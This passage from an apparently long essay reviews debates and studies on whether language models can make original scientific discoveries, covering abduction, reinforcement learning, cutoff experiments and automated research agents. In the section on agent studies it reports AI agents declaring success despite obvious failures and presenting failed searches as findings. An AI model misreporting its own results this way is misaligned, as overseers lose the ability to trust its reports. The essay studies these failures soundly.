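- Abduction looks for an explanation of something surprising. If the street is wet this morning, it probably rained overnight.

Abduction can go wrong, since a street may be wet because a street-cleaning lorry passed rather than because it rained. It is also much harder when nobody has yet stated the rule that would explain the result, and Zahavy is concerned with this harder kind.

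His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a sealed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. This "equivalence principle" became a starting assumption of the theory he completed in 1915.

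Zahavy's argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions, because deduction begins from them.
2. Induction could not have supplied Einstein's assumptions, because the data gave almost no sign that Newton's theory was wrong.
3. Einstein therefore needed an abductive leap, and he made it by simulating physical sensations in his mind.
4. Language models have only text and no physical experience to simulate, so they cannot make such a leap.

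History supports the premise about induction fairly well. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A program that revised its theory only to reduce prediction errors would have had hardly any to correct.

Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but wrongly concluded that these did not agree with Newton's in weak gravity. Zahavy also thinks a model could notice that Newton's physics conflicts with the theory of electromagnetism, but could not propose the assumption that resolves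 the conflict.

He also limits the argument to the physical sciences. He believes the leap is still necessary in mathematics and computer science, but that something other than physical sensation may ground it. So even if he is right about Einstein, he has not shown that a model can't invent a training algorithm.

### Does the leap need a body?

Einstein may well have worked by imagining how falling feels, but other people might reach new principles in other ways. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, give Max Planck as a counterexample. Planck did not need to simulate any bodily experience when, in 1900, he explained the light that hot bodies give off by assuming that energy comes in packets of size *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the light's frequency and *h* is a constant.

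Even in Einstein's case, the observation inside the box doesn't require a body. A research agent can write a short program that simulates the accelerating box using only Newton's laws, and in the simulation a hammer and a feather reach the floor together. Einstein's contribution was to treat this coincidence as a law of nature and extend it to light and clocks, a step that a more vivid simulation would not have given him.

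This is also a problem for Zahavy's proposed remedy. He wants to connect AI to "world models", such as DeepMind's Genie, which generate an environment that an agent can act in. An AI could then run its own version of the thought experiment, for example by cutting the lift's cable. That might well improve its grasp of physics, but it would still have to work out which of its observations should become an axiom.

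Zahavy accepts that the ARC-AGI puzzles measure the logical part of abduction. A solver sees two to five examples of one coloured grid changing into another, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first version. Zahavy can reply that the puzzles involve no physical sensation, but then his case depends entirely on the claim about embodiment.

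A reply called *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the leap into four steps and tests whether models can do the first two, which are to abandon their usual answer when the stated constraints rule it out and then to find a correct one. Several models could do both. But the experimenters supplied the constraints, while Einstein had to come up with his own. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) questions the framework, arguing that none of deduction, induction or abduction alone explains where new mathematics comes from.

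### Byrnes and LeCun

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing language models with the brain. He thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. People can go further, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they had no grammatical language to copy and created their own. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained on no grammatical text would do the same.

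Byrnes infers that the brain uses a much more powerful learning algorithm, which nobody has yet worked out. He expects language models to help someone discover it, much as search engines and programming libraries do, but not to discover it themselves. In the later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, he still expected a qualitatively different next generation of AI, although the capability of Anthropic's coding agent had surprised his interviewer.

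The brain is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but it isn't evidence of who will find it. For that, Byrnes relies on his argument that there is a limit to how far language models can go. One reader of his essay pointed out that developers no longer train models by imitation alone. Proof checkers and experiments can reward a correct answer that no person has written. Byrnes says he could be wrong about how far language models will go.

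Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has said language models are not a path to superintelligence, and he believes a capable AI needs an internal model of the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he thinks the first human-level AI may still use deep learning (the training of large neural networks) but will not be a language model.

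LeCun's claim is about what kind of system will reach human-level intelligence, so he could be right even if a language model designs its own replacement. For this kind of bootstrapping, the model only needs to be able to find a better design.

Astral Codex Ten also roughly estimates how long the next paradigm might take, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that however long a wait has lasted, it has an even chance of lasting at least that long again. The transformer is nine years old, so an advance of similar importance would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. The rule doesn't include any change in who does the research, so the wait could be much shorter if models become good at it.

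### Recombination in human research

Perhaps a model can only recombine ideas from its training data, but many of the discoveries that scientists value most, like the transformer, are recombinations too.

In *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019), Shi and Evans studied tens of millions of research papers and patents and built a statistical model to predict which topics and sources researchers would combine in the following year. The model predicted most combinations well. Papers and patents with combinations to which the model gave a low probability were more likely to attract exceptional citations and major awards. Most of these breakthroughs occurred when researchers from a distant field unexpectedly solved a problem.

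A language model is trained on text from almost every field, so it has plenty of material for combinations of this sort. Ten thousand concepts make about 50 million pairs and 170 billion groups of three, and most of these combinations have probably never appeared in print. A combination can therefore be historically new even when all of its parts are in the training data.

The same study also gives sceptics some support. The valuable combinations were improbable, whereas the first stage of a language model's training rewards it for predicting what is probable. Improbability alone doesn't show that a combination is valuable, because Shi and Evans could study only combinations that somebody had thought worth publishing or patenting, and nearly all of the 170 billion groups are presumably useless.

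In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) argue that models extrapolate from patterns in their training data, in a direction set by the prompt. On this account, a model can produce something new, but experiments would have to show how far it can move from familiar material.

### Fixed weights

A model's weights usually stay the same after training, however much work the model does. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern Branwen, a writer known for long essays on AI and statistics, compares this to amnesia. He knows of no one in history who produced a major novelty while unable to form new memories. Balani and Panda also blame fixed weights, arguing that a system will revise its beliefs only if its errors have physical consequences for it, and that they have none for a model with fixed weights, whatever its size.

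OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture with fixed weights, which these arguments would rule out. A model can revise an idea while it reasons, because everything it has written so far affects what it writes next. A research agent can also keep notes, and AlphaEvolve stores its best programs in a database for later use.

Fixed weights are probably a more serious handicap in long projects. Einstein spent eight years on general relativity and had to learn a new branch of geometry along the way. An agent on a project that long would have to write down everything it learned and reread the relevant notes when it needed them.

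The training objective matters more for a single idea, because text prediction favours the usual answer, as Howard and Karpathy complained. But developers can change the objective, and already do when they use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether this lets a model solve problems it could not solve before.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

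Researchers had seen programs discover new strategies in Go through reinforcement learning, and many expected language models to do the same.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

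pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes the model's chance of solving each at the first attempt as follows:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

On the first attempt, the trained model does ten times as well as the untrained model. With 256 attempts, the untrained model does better, because it occasionally solves problem B and training has eliminated those rare solutions.

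Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers read some of the reasoning to check that the original models were not just guessing. They looked at 25 school-level problems that the original model rarely solved, and for 24 of them the model had produced at least one correct solution with valid reasoning.

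They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. But training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training has trouble with the hardest problems. In a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is right, it scores about +2.6 and the seven wrong ones score about −0.4, so the update makes the right answer more likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

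Cai and colleagues identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a few worked solutions from a teacher, and then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. Three rounds of this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But the new ideas may have come from the teacher, and a model at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

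Other replies argue that reinforcement learning adds abilities even without a teacher. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable, so the total can fall even when the model has learned to solve new ones. Some of these changes would happen by chance. A problem that a model solves on average once in 500 attempts has a 60 per cent chance of going unsolved in a batch of 256, so it could look unsolvable in one batch and solvable in the next. However, the paper also reports that training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to explain by chance.

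*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides. It finds that models rely heavily on features they already have and improve mostly on easy problems. Learning from hard problems can help them solve new ones, but they then forget how to solve some easy ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) accordingly recommends that developers treat preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate tasks.

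Experiments with new strategies are less encouraging. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved skills a model had practised, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a different strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on chains of small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning taught models that had already seen chains of two problems to solve chains of three to five. Models that had not seen those examples did not improve, even though they could solve each problem separately. The paper notes that an earlier study found the opposite, so the result may depend on the task.

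So Yue and colleagues were right about the usual effect of this training, but too pessimistic about what it can do under better conditions. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small models tested on problems with known answers. Laboratories train their best models with far more computation, so these results may not apply to them.

Whether a solution was "already in" the original model also matters less than it seems, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, however small. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and the original model would choose each one correctly half the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. If training raises the chance at each step to 99 per cent, the model will write the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. Training has only made existing choices more likely, but a large search can now find a proof that no search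 could have found before.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain the answer given enough attempts, but they reply that the original models in their experiments succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts. This shows that those solutions were within practical reach before training, though it doesn't show that every solution a heavily trained model finds was also within reach beforehand.

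### Smith's conclusion about sampling

In Smith's experiment, most versions of the research loop failed to beat the best of a set of independent draws. On separate genetic data, the best result from a loop and the best single draw differed by less than 0.002. Smith concluded, much as Yue did, that such agents do not reason beyond what training put in their weights, and that automated research is "sampling, selection, and remixing".

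However, the experiment can't show where the ideas came from. A model that produces an equally good program in one draw may have remembered the method or worked out a new one, and the scores would be the same.

Smith says his agent's program uses strategies that no existing tool uses. One chooses starting patterns by both how often and how consistently they occur. If he is right, remixing produced something new to the field, though far from a breakthrough. His agents could also search the web and occasionally looked up standard methods, so some of what their programs contain may not have come from the weights.

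### A model that has never read about relativity

One way to test originality is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery. General relativity is the usual example. A researcher could train a model on everything printed before 1907 and ask it for a better theory of gravity.

If the model proposed the equivalence principle and worked out that gravity should bend light, that would refute the claim that language models are structurally incapable of such a leap. But the number of answers the model gave, and who picked the good one, would matter. An examiner who knows Einstein's theory and picks the closest of 1,024 answers contributes as much information as ten yes-or-no hints. To avoid this, the model should choose its best answer before anyone else sees the rest.

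The question can also reveal too much of the answer. Someone who asks for a theory in which gravity and acceleration are the same has supplied the crucial idea. Even asking how to replace Newton's theory tells the model that the theory needs replacing, which most physicists in 1907 did not believe.

A failure would show much less than a success. The surviving text from before 1907 is a small fraction of what today's models are trained on, so the model might just be bad at physics. Nearly every physicist at the time also failed to find the theory. The researcher would need to check that the model could solve the textbook problems of the period, and then test it on easier discoveries, including some that several people made independently. If it made those discoveries and failed only on general relativity, sceptics would have much better evidence.

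Later knowledge that leaks into the training data could invalidate a success, because the model may have read the idea instead of forming it. A library may date a scanned book by its first edition even though the scan includes a preface from 1950. Later ideas might also enter when a modern model corrects the scans, or through the conversations researchers use to teach the model being tested to answer questions. Researchers can check for leaks by asking that model about later events that nobody could have inferred, such as who won an election in 1920. If it does better than guessing, later text has probably got in. If it does no better, the data could still contain a leak, and a single paragraph about relativity might be enough to give the model the idea.

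For AI research, a more useful version of this experiment would stop the training text at the end of 2016 and ask the model for a better way to translate sentences. There is far more text from before 2017 than from before 1907, and an automatic test could score every design. The model would have read about attention, as the inventors of the transformer had. If it proposed dropping recurrence, it would have made the kind of discovery this dispute is about.

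### Forecasting 4,760 scientific results

Ordinary models also have cutoffs, because each stops learning from new text at some date. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, used this to test six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They collected 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026 and turned them into four kinds of question. The scores below are for results published after each model's cutoff:

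| Question | GPT-5.4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will scientists achieve this result by a given date? | 49.1% correct | Chance is 50%; always answering "no" gets 57% |
| Which of four approaches will work? | 79.2% correct | Chance is 25% |
| How could someone solve this problem? | 5.0 out of 10 | The other five models scored 3.3 to 4.2 |
| When will the result appear? | 9.5 months too late on average | All six models guessed too late on average |

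In one study, researchers found a way to strengthen pain relief in mice from drugs that act on the brain's opioid receptor, without worsening the drugs' effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 picked the wrong mechanism from four options and predicted that the result would come in November 2029, almost four years too late.

GPT-5.4 usually picked the right approach when it was among the options. When the model had to propose its own, graders gave it only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists had done. Its proposals scored higher on feasibility, and their novelty score was 4.9, about twice that of the older GPT-4o.

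A low similarity score doesn't show that an idea was bad, because a problem can have several good solutions and scientists had published only one of them. The score measures how well a model predicts what people will do, so someone with an original approach would also score badly.

The questions about whether a result would happen are even harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 was right only 50.3 per cent of the time on results published before its training cutoff, so its failure on later results can't be attributed specifically to poor foresight. Many of the questions also describe findings so detailed that "no" is a sensible answer for anyone who hasn't seen the paper.

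Wu and colleagues also let models search the web for material from before their cutoffs, which improved the forecasts but did not remove the errors. The results are a good reason to distrust these models' predictions about which projects will succeed, but they are only indirect evidence about whether a model can come up with the idea for a project. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra.

### The debate over novel insights

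In 2025 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski asked on an online forum whether anyone could name an insight from a language model that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and was apparently not in the model's training data. Cole Wyeth, another participant, had claimed that models could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods but not do novel research. Demski thought it plausible that models could do novel research.

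The early answers were weak. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz had reported that OpenAI's o1-pro gave him a remarkable idea about why immune cells become exhausted when they fight cancer, but the person who relayed this couldn't judge whether the idea was new. Unutmaz had also told the model which analogy to use. Others mentioned FunSearch, but a sceptic could credit its search through millions of programs.

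A stronger candidate was Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents that proposes hypotheses. In two days it suggested an explanation for how certain drug-resistant bacteria spread. José Penadés and his colleagues had reached the same explanation after years of work but had not yet published it. Co-Scientist also offered four other hypotheses, one of which the team had never considered. Testing a model on an unpublished result is a small version of the cutoff experiment, with the same weakness, since the team's earlier papers may have contained much of the answer.

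*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) cites laboratory confirmation of selected Co-Scientist predictions as one reason Zahavy's limit is still disputed. But those predictions were hypotheses within existing biology, and Zahavy was writing about the axioms of a new theory.

The mathematical discoveries of 2026 have since made Wyeth's original claim very hard to defend. The unit distance proof was not in anyone's published work, and experts called its central idea original. Sceptics can still say that no model has created a theory as important as general relativity, but very few people have either. To show a difference between people and models, sceptics would need to compare them on more ordinary discoveries.

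### Looking for connections in the background

Like the forum debate, Gwern's essay began with the question of why models that knew an enormous amount seemed to have produced no breakthroughs. He pointed to their fixed weights and suggested that they also lack anything like daydreaming. People often have their best ideas while thinking about something else, but a model works only on the task in its prompt.

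His remedy is a loop that runs when nobody is using the model:

1. The system picks two stored facts at random.
2. One model looks for an interesting connection between them.
3. Another model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The system stores the good results, which it can then combine with other facts.

The loop works only if ideas are easier to judge than to produce. Developers could also train the next model on the stored results, so that it would retain what earlier models had found. Gwern guesses that all this might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use, because almost every pair of facts would yield no useful idea.

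Sean Goedecke tried to build something similar and found that simply giving a model two ideas and asking for connections worked poorly. He used o3, GPT-4.1 and other models of early 2025, so newer ones might do better. One reader argued in a forum discussion of Gwern's essay that the lack of new ideas was a practical rather than fundamental limit. The unit distance proof supports that view, since a model found it while working on an assigned problem, without daydreaming.

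The loop would be most useful for finding questions that nobody has thought to assign. Its weak point is the model that judges the results. Suppose a system tries all 50 million pairs of 10,000 facts, and one pair in 100,000 leads to a valuable idea. A judge that recognises 90 per cent of the valuable ideas and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the others would pass about 450 good ideas and 500,000 bad ones, and someone would still have to separate them.

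## Choosing problems and judging results without an automatic test

Models can now propose far more ideas than anyone can test, so someone has to decide which are worth testing. Researchers use the word "taste" for the ability to choose worthwhile questions, approaches and experiments before seeing the results. They also need it midway through a project, when the first results are weak and they have to decide whether to persist, redesign the experiment or start again.

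### Why choices matter more when the work is cheap

Suppose a researcher has enough chips to run twenty experiments a month but only has time to program five. A poorly chosen experiment wastes some of her time, but she has chips to spare. If an agent then writes the code in minutes, she can run all twenty and has time to think of two hundred. Chips are now the bottleneck, and her results depend mainly on which twenty experiments she picks.

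Two researchers with the same chips can therefore get very different results:

| | 5% of ideas work | 20% of ideas work |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes in 20 experiments | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one success | 64% | 99% |
| Experiments needed to expect 4 successes | 80 | 20 |

The researcher with the better hit rate gets as much from her chips as the other would from four times as many. If a laboratory had a million automated researchers and a fixed supply of chips, improving their taste would have the same effect as adding many more chips.

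Comparing hit rates assumes that all successes are worth the same. A researcher can raise her hit rate by trying only small, safe changes, but she is then unlikely to find anything important. Good taste means choosing experiments with a high expected value, even when that means a long run of failures.

### Two research questions without a score

When agents improve a training program against a fixed measure of loss, somebody has already decided what counts as better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a measure. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those researchers then graded the results. Because the papers' findings were not public, the agents could not look them up or remember them from training.

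One paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other, by a group that included researchers in Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the old. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

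Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model credits, additional credits for chips, and full web access. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The agents originally had five days, but the team gave them a sixth after both submitted drafts that they themselves rated below the standard for acceptance.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical fault that people had to fix was a bug in the harness. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers who wrote the original papers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

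Both authors nevertheless rejected the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1.

The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model that might reveal a change in the data. None worked well, so it wrote a paper arguing that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who graded the other paper, found the choice of experiments bizarre and suspected the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Both papers were very hard to read, even after the team asked for a clearer draft, and both exceeded the conference's page limit.

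### Early commitment and unused money

The agents settled on a direction much too early. The one working on personas had planned to compare three methods over roughly two days. It tested the first, got some encouraging results and stopped exploring after five hours. The other considered and discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and never tried a fundamentally different one after that, although it had more than four days left.

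If a small, quick experiment has only a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops each hypothesis after one such test will discard 70 per cent of its correct ones. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so this process tended to leave them with the weakest.

The agents had enough budget left to run better tests. One spent just over a third of its model credits and the other about 40 per cent, although both could check their budgets at any time and had instructions to use what remained. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

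That reviewer was another agent, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. In fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. For example, it pointed out that the failure of six statistics did not show that no statistic would work. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they seldom redesigned an experiment and never started again. This was partly because the serious objections arrived in a long list with many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

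Kirgis and colleagues suggest that judging research may be easier for models than producing it, in which case developers could use AI reviews as a training signal. But both papers reviewed in the experiment were bad, so the results don't show whether an AI reviewer can distinguish good papers from bad ones or simply rejects everything.

### How much two rejections show

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may well have undervalued an unfamiliar approach. Such bias probably doesn't explain the scores, since their main complaints were about small, hand-picked data sets and conclusions that did not follow, and the AI reviewers made many of the same complaints.

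The lack of a human comparison is harder to dismiss. The original authors had months, and nobody gave another researcher the same question, six days and the same budget. A good researcher might also have produced a weak paper, but probably would not have stopped with most of the money unspent. The agents' use of their resources is therefore better evidence of poor judgement than the scores are.

The setup may have held the agents back in other ways. They had to produce a paper and could not report that they had no worthwhile result, which perhaps encouraged them to present a failed search as a finding. The bug in the harness also erased some of their working memory, fourteen times in one run and five in the other. To check whether the harness was to blame, the team repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The new agent found a real data set in which the data had shifted, which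 was better than the artificial shifts the first agent had mostly used. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly. It too ended with a negative result and no new contribution.

The team disagreed about the cause. Some members blamed a lack of creativity, and others thought the agents had reasoned badly or become locked into an early belief. An agent that can't think of a better experiment needs new ideas, while one that is locked into a belief might only need to hand over to a new agent that hasn't seen the history of failed attempts. The agents could have done this but rarely did.

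Several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they say this could have influenced the study's design and their reading of the logs. They published the reviews and a survey of their collaborators, whose median prediction was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They also acknowledge that a laboratory may not need research of this kind to build better models.

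Some AI-written papers have done better with reviewers. Sakana AI's AI Scientist, described in a 2026 *Nature* paper, produced three papers that its developers selected for submission to a workshop at another AI conference in 2025. One scored high enough to be accepted. Intology, another company, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main conference of a leading language-research association. People helped prepare the manuscript.

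These are real successes, but they are weak evidence of how often the systems produce good work, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a chain of six agents produce a machine-learning paper. Three failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper that passed human and AI review at Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author.

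The failures included favouring whatever was common in the training data, as Karpathy had complained, and letting plans drift when the work became difficult. The agents also lost track of earlier work, lacked knowledge of the field and designed poor experiments. They declared success despite obvious failures, whereas the later agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up their more exciting claims too easily. Telling agents to be more sceptical would help with the first problem but probably worsen the second.

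### Do agents choose what researchers choose?

Grading a paper takes an expert days, so others have looked for a measure of taste that they can apply to thousands of ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents based on six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025. They then measured how well the proposals matched papers published from January to August 2026. As a human baseline, they measured how well those papers matched one another.

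The agents reached about 26 per cent of the human level in the literature they cited and 18 per cent in their ideas. The human level is itself low, because researchers rarely have the same idea. It averaged about 12 per cent for ideas on the study's scale, so the agents scored about 2 per cent.

The score for ideas gives more weight to rarer kinds of agreement. If a fraction *p* of human papers share an element with another human paper, that element has a weight of −log₂ *p*. In research on machine-learning systems, 43 per cent of papers shared a motivation with another paper and 4 per cent shared an approach, so motivation has a weight of about 1.2 and approach has a weight of about 4.6.

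Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents take up a field's directions but seldom arrive at its concrete approaches. The following percentages are averages over the four fields for agents that received no assigned topic:

| Share of 2026 papers matched on | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24.3 | 35.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 6.2 | 11.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
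| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

People also share problems far more often than approaches, so much of the drop from left to right is not due to AI. Compared with the human level, Llama 4 Scout did no worse on approaches than on problems. The conclusion fits DeepSeek-V4-Flash better. When its agents received topics and could read one another's proposals, they covered most of the tasks and methods that people used in research on automated science, but only about half of the task-method pairings. Even then, they rarely reached the same ideas as people.

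A typical mismatch concerned models that consist of many specialised parts and lose time loading them into memory. The human paper described retraining the model to reuse recently loaded parts. One proposal instead added a system to predict which parts the model would need next, without changing the model itself. Another did propose the retraining. Generating more proposals helped only a little, and the matches levelled off well below the human level even when the agents wrote as many proposals as there were papers.

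*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) used a simpler test. Models read a description of a recent machine-learning project and its results, then chose between two next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and one taken from a similar paper. Each of eight models saw 80 pairs in both orders, and agreement counted only if the model chose the authors' option both times. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and the models scored between 45 and 67.5 per cent.

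Ten human volunteers, who saw each pair in only one order, picked the authors' option 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A rule that simply picked the option worded more like the project's description would have agreed with the authors in 80 per cent of pairs, so high agreement does not necessarily show taste.

### Is agreement the right measure?

Breakthroughs often surprise the field, so a measure of agreement with specialists could penalise the most important ideas. Most specialists believed the unit distance conjecture, for example, and a model that shared their judgement would not have looked for a counterexample.

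In *IdeaTaste*, Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals by far the lowest ratings. The reviewers read a sample of proposals and human papers without knowing which was which. On average, they gave Llama's proposals 22.5 out of 100, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 46.9, and the human papers 49.5, although DeepSeek's proposals matched very few papers. Each model had only 16 proposals in the sample, so the exact order could easily change, but closer agreement with researchers clearly did not go with better ideas.

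Zhong and colleagues anticipated the objection that proposals matching no human paper might be overlooked opportunities, so they had the reviewers compare them with proposals that did match one. Overlooked opportunities should have done at least as well as the matched proposals, but the reviewers typically judged the unmatched ones worse. They rated the matched proposals 15 points less likely to succeed than the corresponding papers, and the unmatched ones 26 points less likely.

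The comparison favours the papers, because researchers seldom publish ideas that fail. It also compares only averages. If one unmatched proposal in a thousand were brilliant, the sample of 48 would have had about a 5 per cent chance of including one, and reviewers might not have recognised it. Agreement is a reasonable test of whether an agent understands ordinary research in a field, though a poor test of whether it could have an important idea that other people missed. Agents that fail it so badly may well be missing something about ordinary research.

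### From a promising proposal to a result

The alternative is to carry out the ideas and see what happens. In the first large comparison of human and model ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers. Some wrote research ideas, and reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea rated the model's as more novel and slightly less feasible.

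Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from the earlier study, 24 from a model and 19 from experts. They worked for about a hundred hours on average and could adjust the experiments but not the central method. Other experts reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing whose ideas they were. The average scores out of 10 were:

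| | Experts' ideas, before | After | Model's ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas lost their lead on every measure, and their scores fell significantly more than the experts' did, which shows that the model's ideas had looked better than they were. The study does not show that the experts' ideas were better, because their final lead was not statistically significant when each idea counted once.

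The experts' ideas were not impressive either, since an overall score of 4 means rejection at a major conference. They may have kept their best ideas for their own work. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and current models might do much better.

The study also raises doubts about human judgement. Reviewers' scores for proposals mostly correlated only weakly with scores for the finished projects, and for the model's ideas, the correlation on excitement was moderately negative. If experienced reviewers can't tell which proposals will work, a model doesn't need exceptional judgement to match them. But the reviewers were judging strangers' proposals, and researchers may judge better in their own specialities, where they remember what has failed.

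### Can a model learn taste from experiments?

People seem to acquire taste partly by trying many things and seeing what works, so a model might learn it the same way. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the score. A search using this system improved substantially on the standard programs. They also used the system to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model with 30 billion weights proposed changes to a training program.

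On one task, the average accuracy from the model's ideas rose from about 25 to 34 per cent, counting ideas that failed to run as zero, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. On another task, the model learned to repeat itself. Two simple changes made up 51 of its 128 proposals at the start and 119 by the end.

To see why, suppose a safe idea always gains 2 points, while a bold one gains 20 points one time in twenty and otherwise nothing. Bold ideas gain 1 point on average, so training that rewards the average gain will favour the safe idea. Yet a batch of 128 different bold ideas would almost certainly contain a 20-point gain. A research laboratory needs to make its best discovery only once, so it would do better with the bold ideas. Training improved the usual answer but made rare ones less likely, as it did on the mathematical problems that Yue and colleagues studied.

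Rewarding variety or the best result in a batch might help, but the first attempts to reward variety showed no clear gains, and the researchers stopped them early. Trehan and Chopra asked models what a project with these results should do next. The project's researchers had recommended a better program for carrying out complicated ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 instead suggested fixing the training method and gave a sensible reason, that the central problem was the failure to improve the best ideas.

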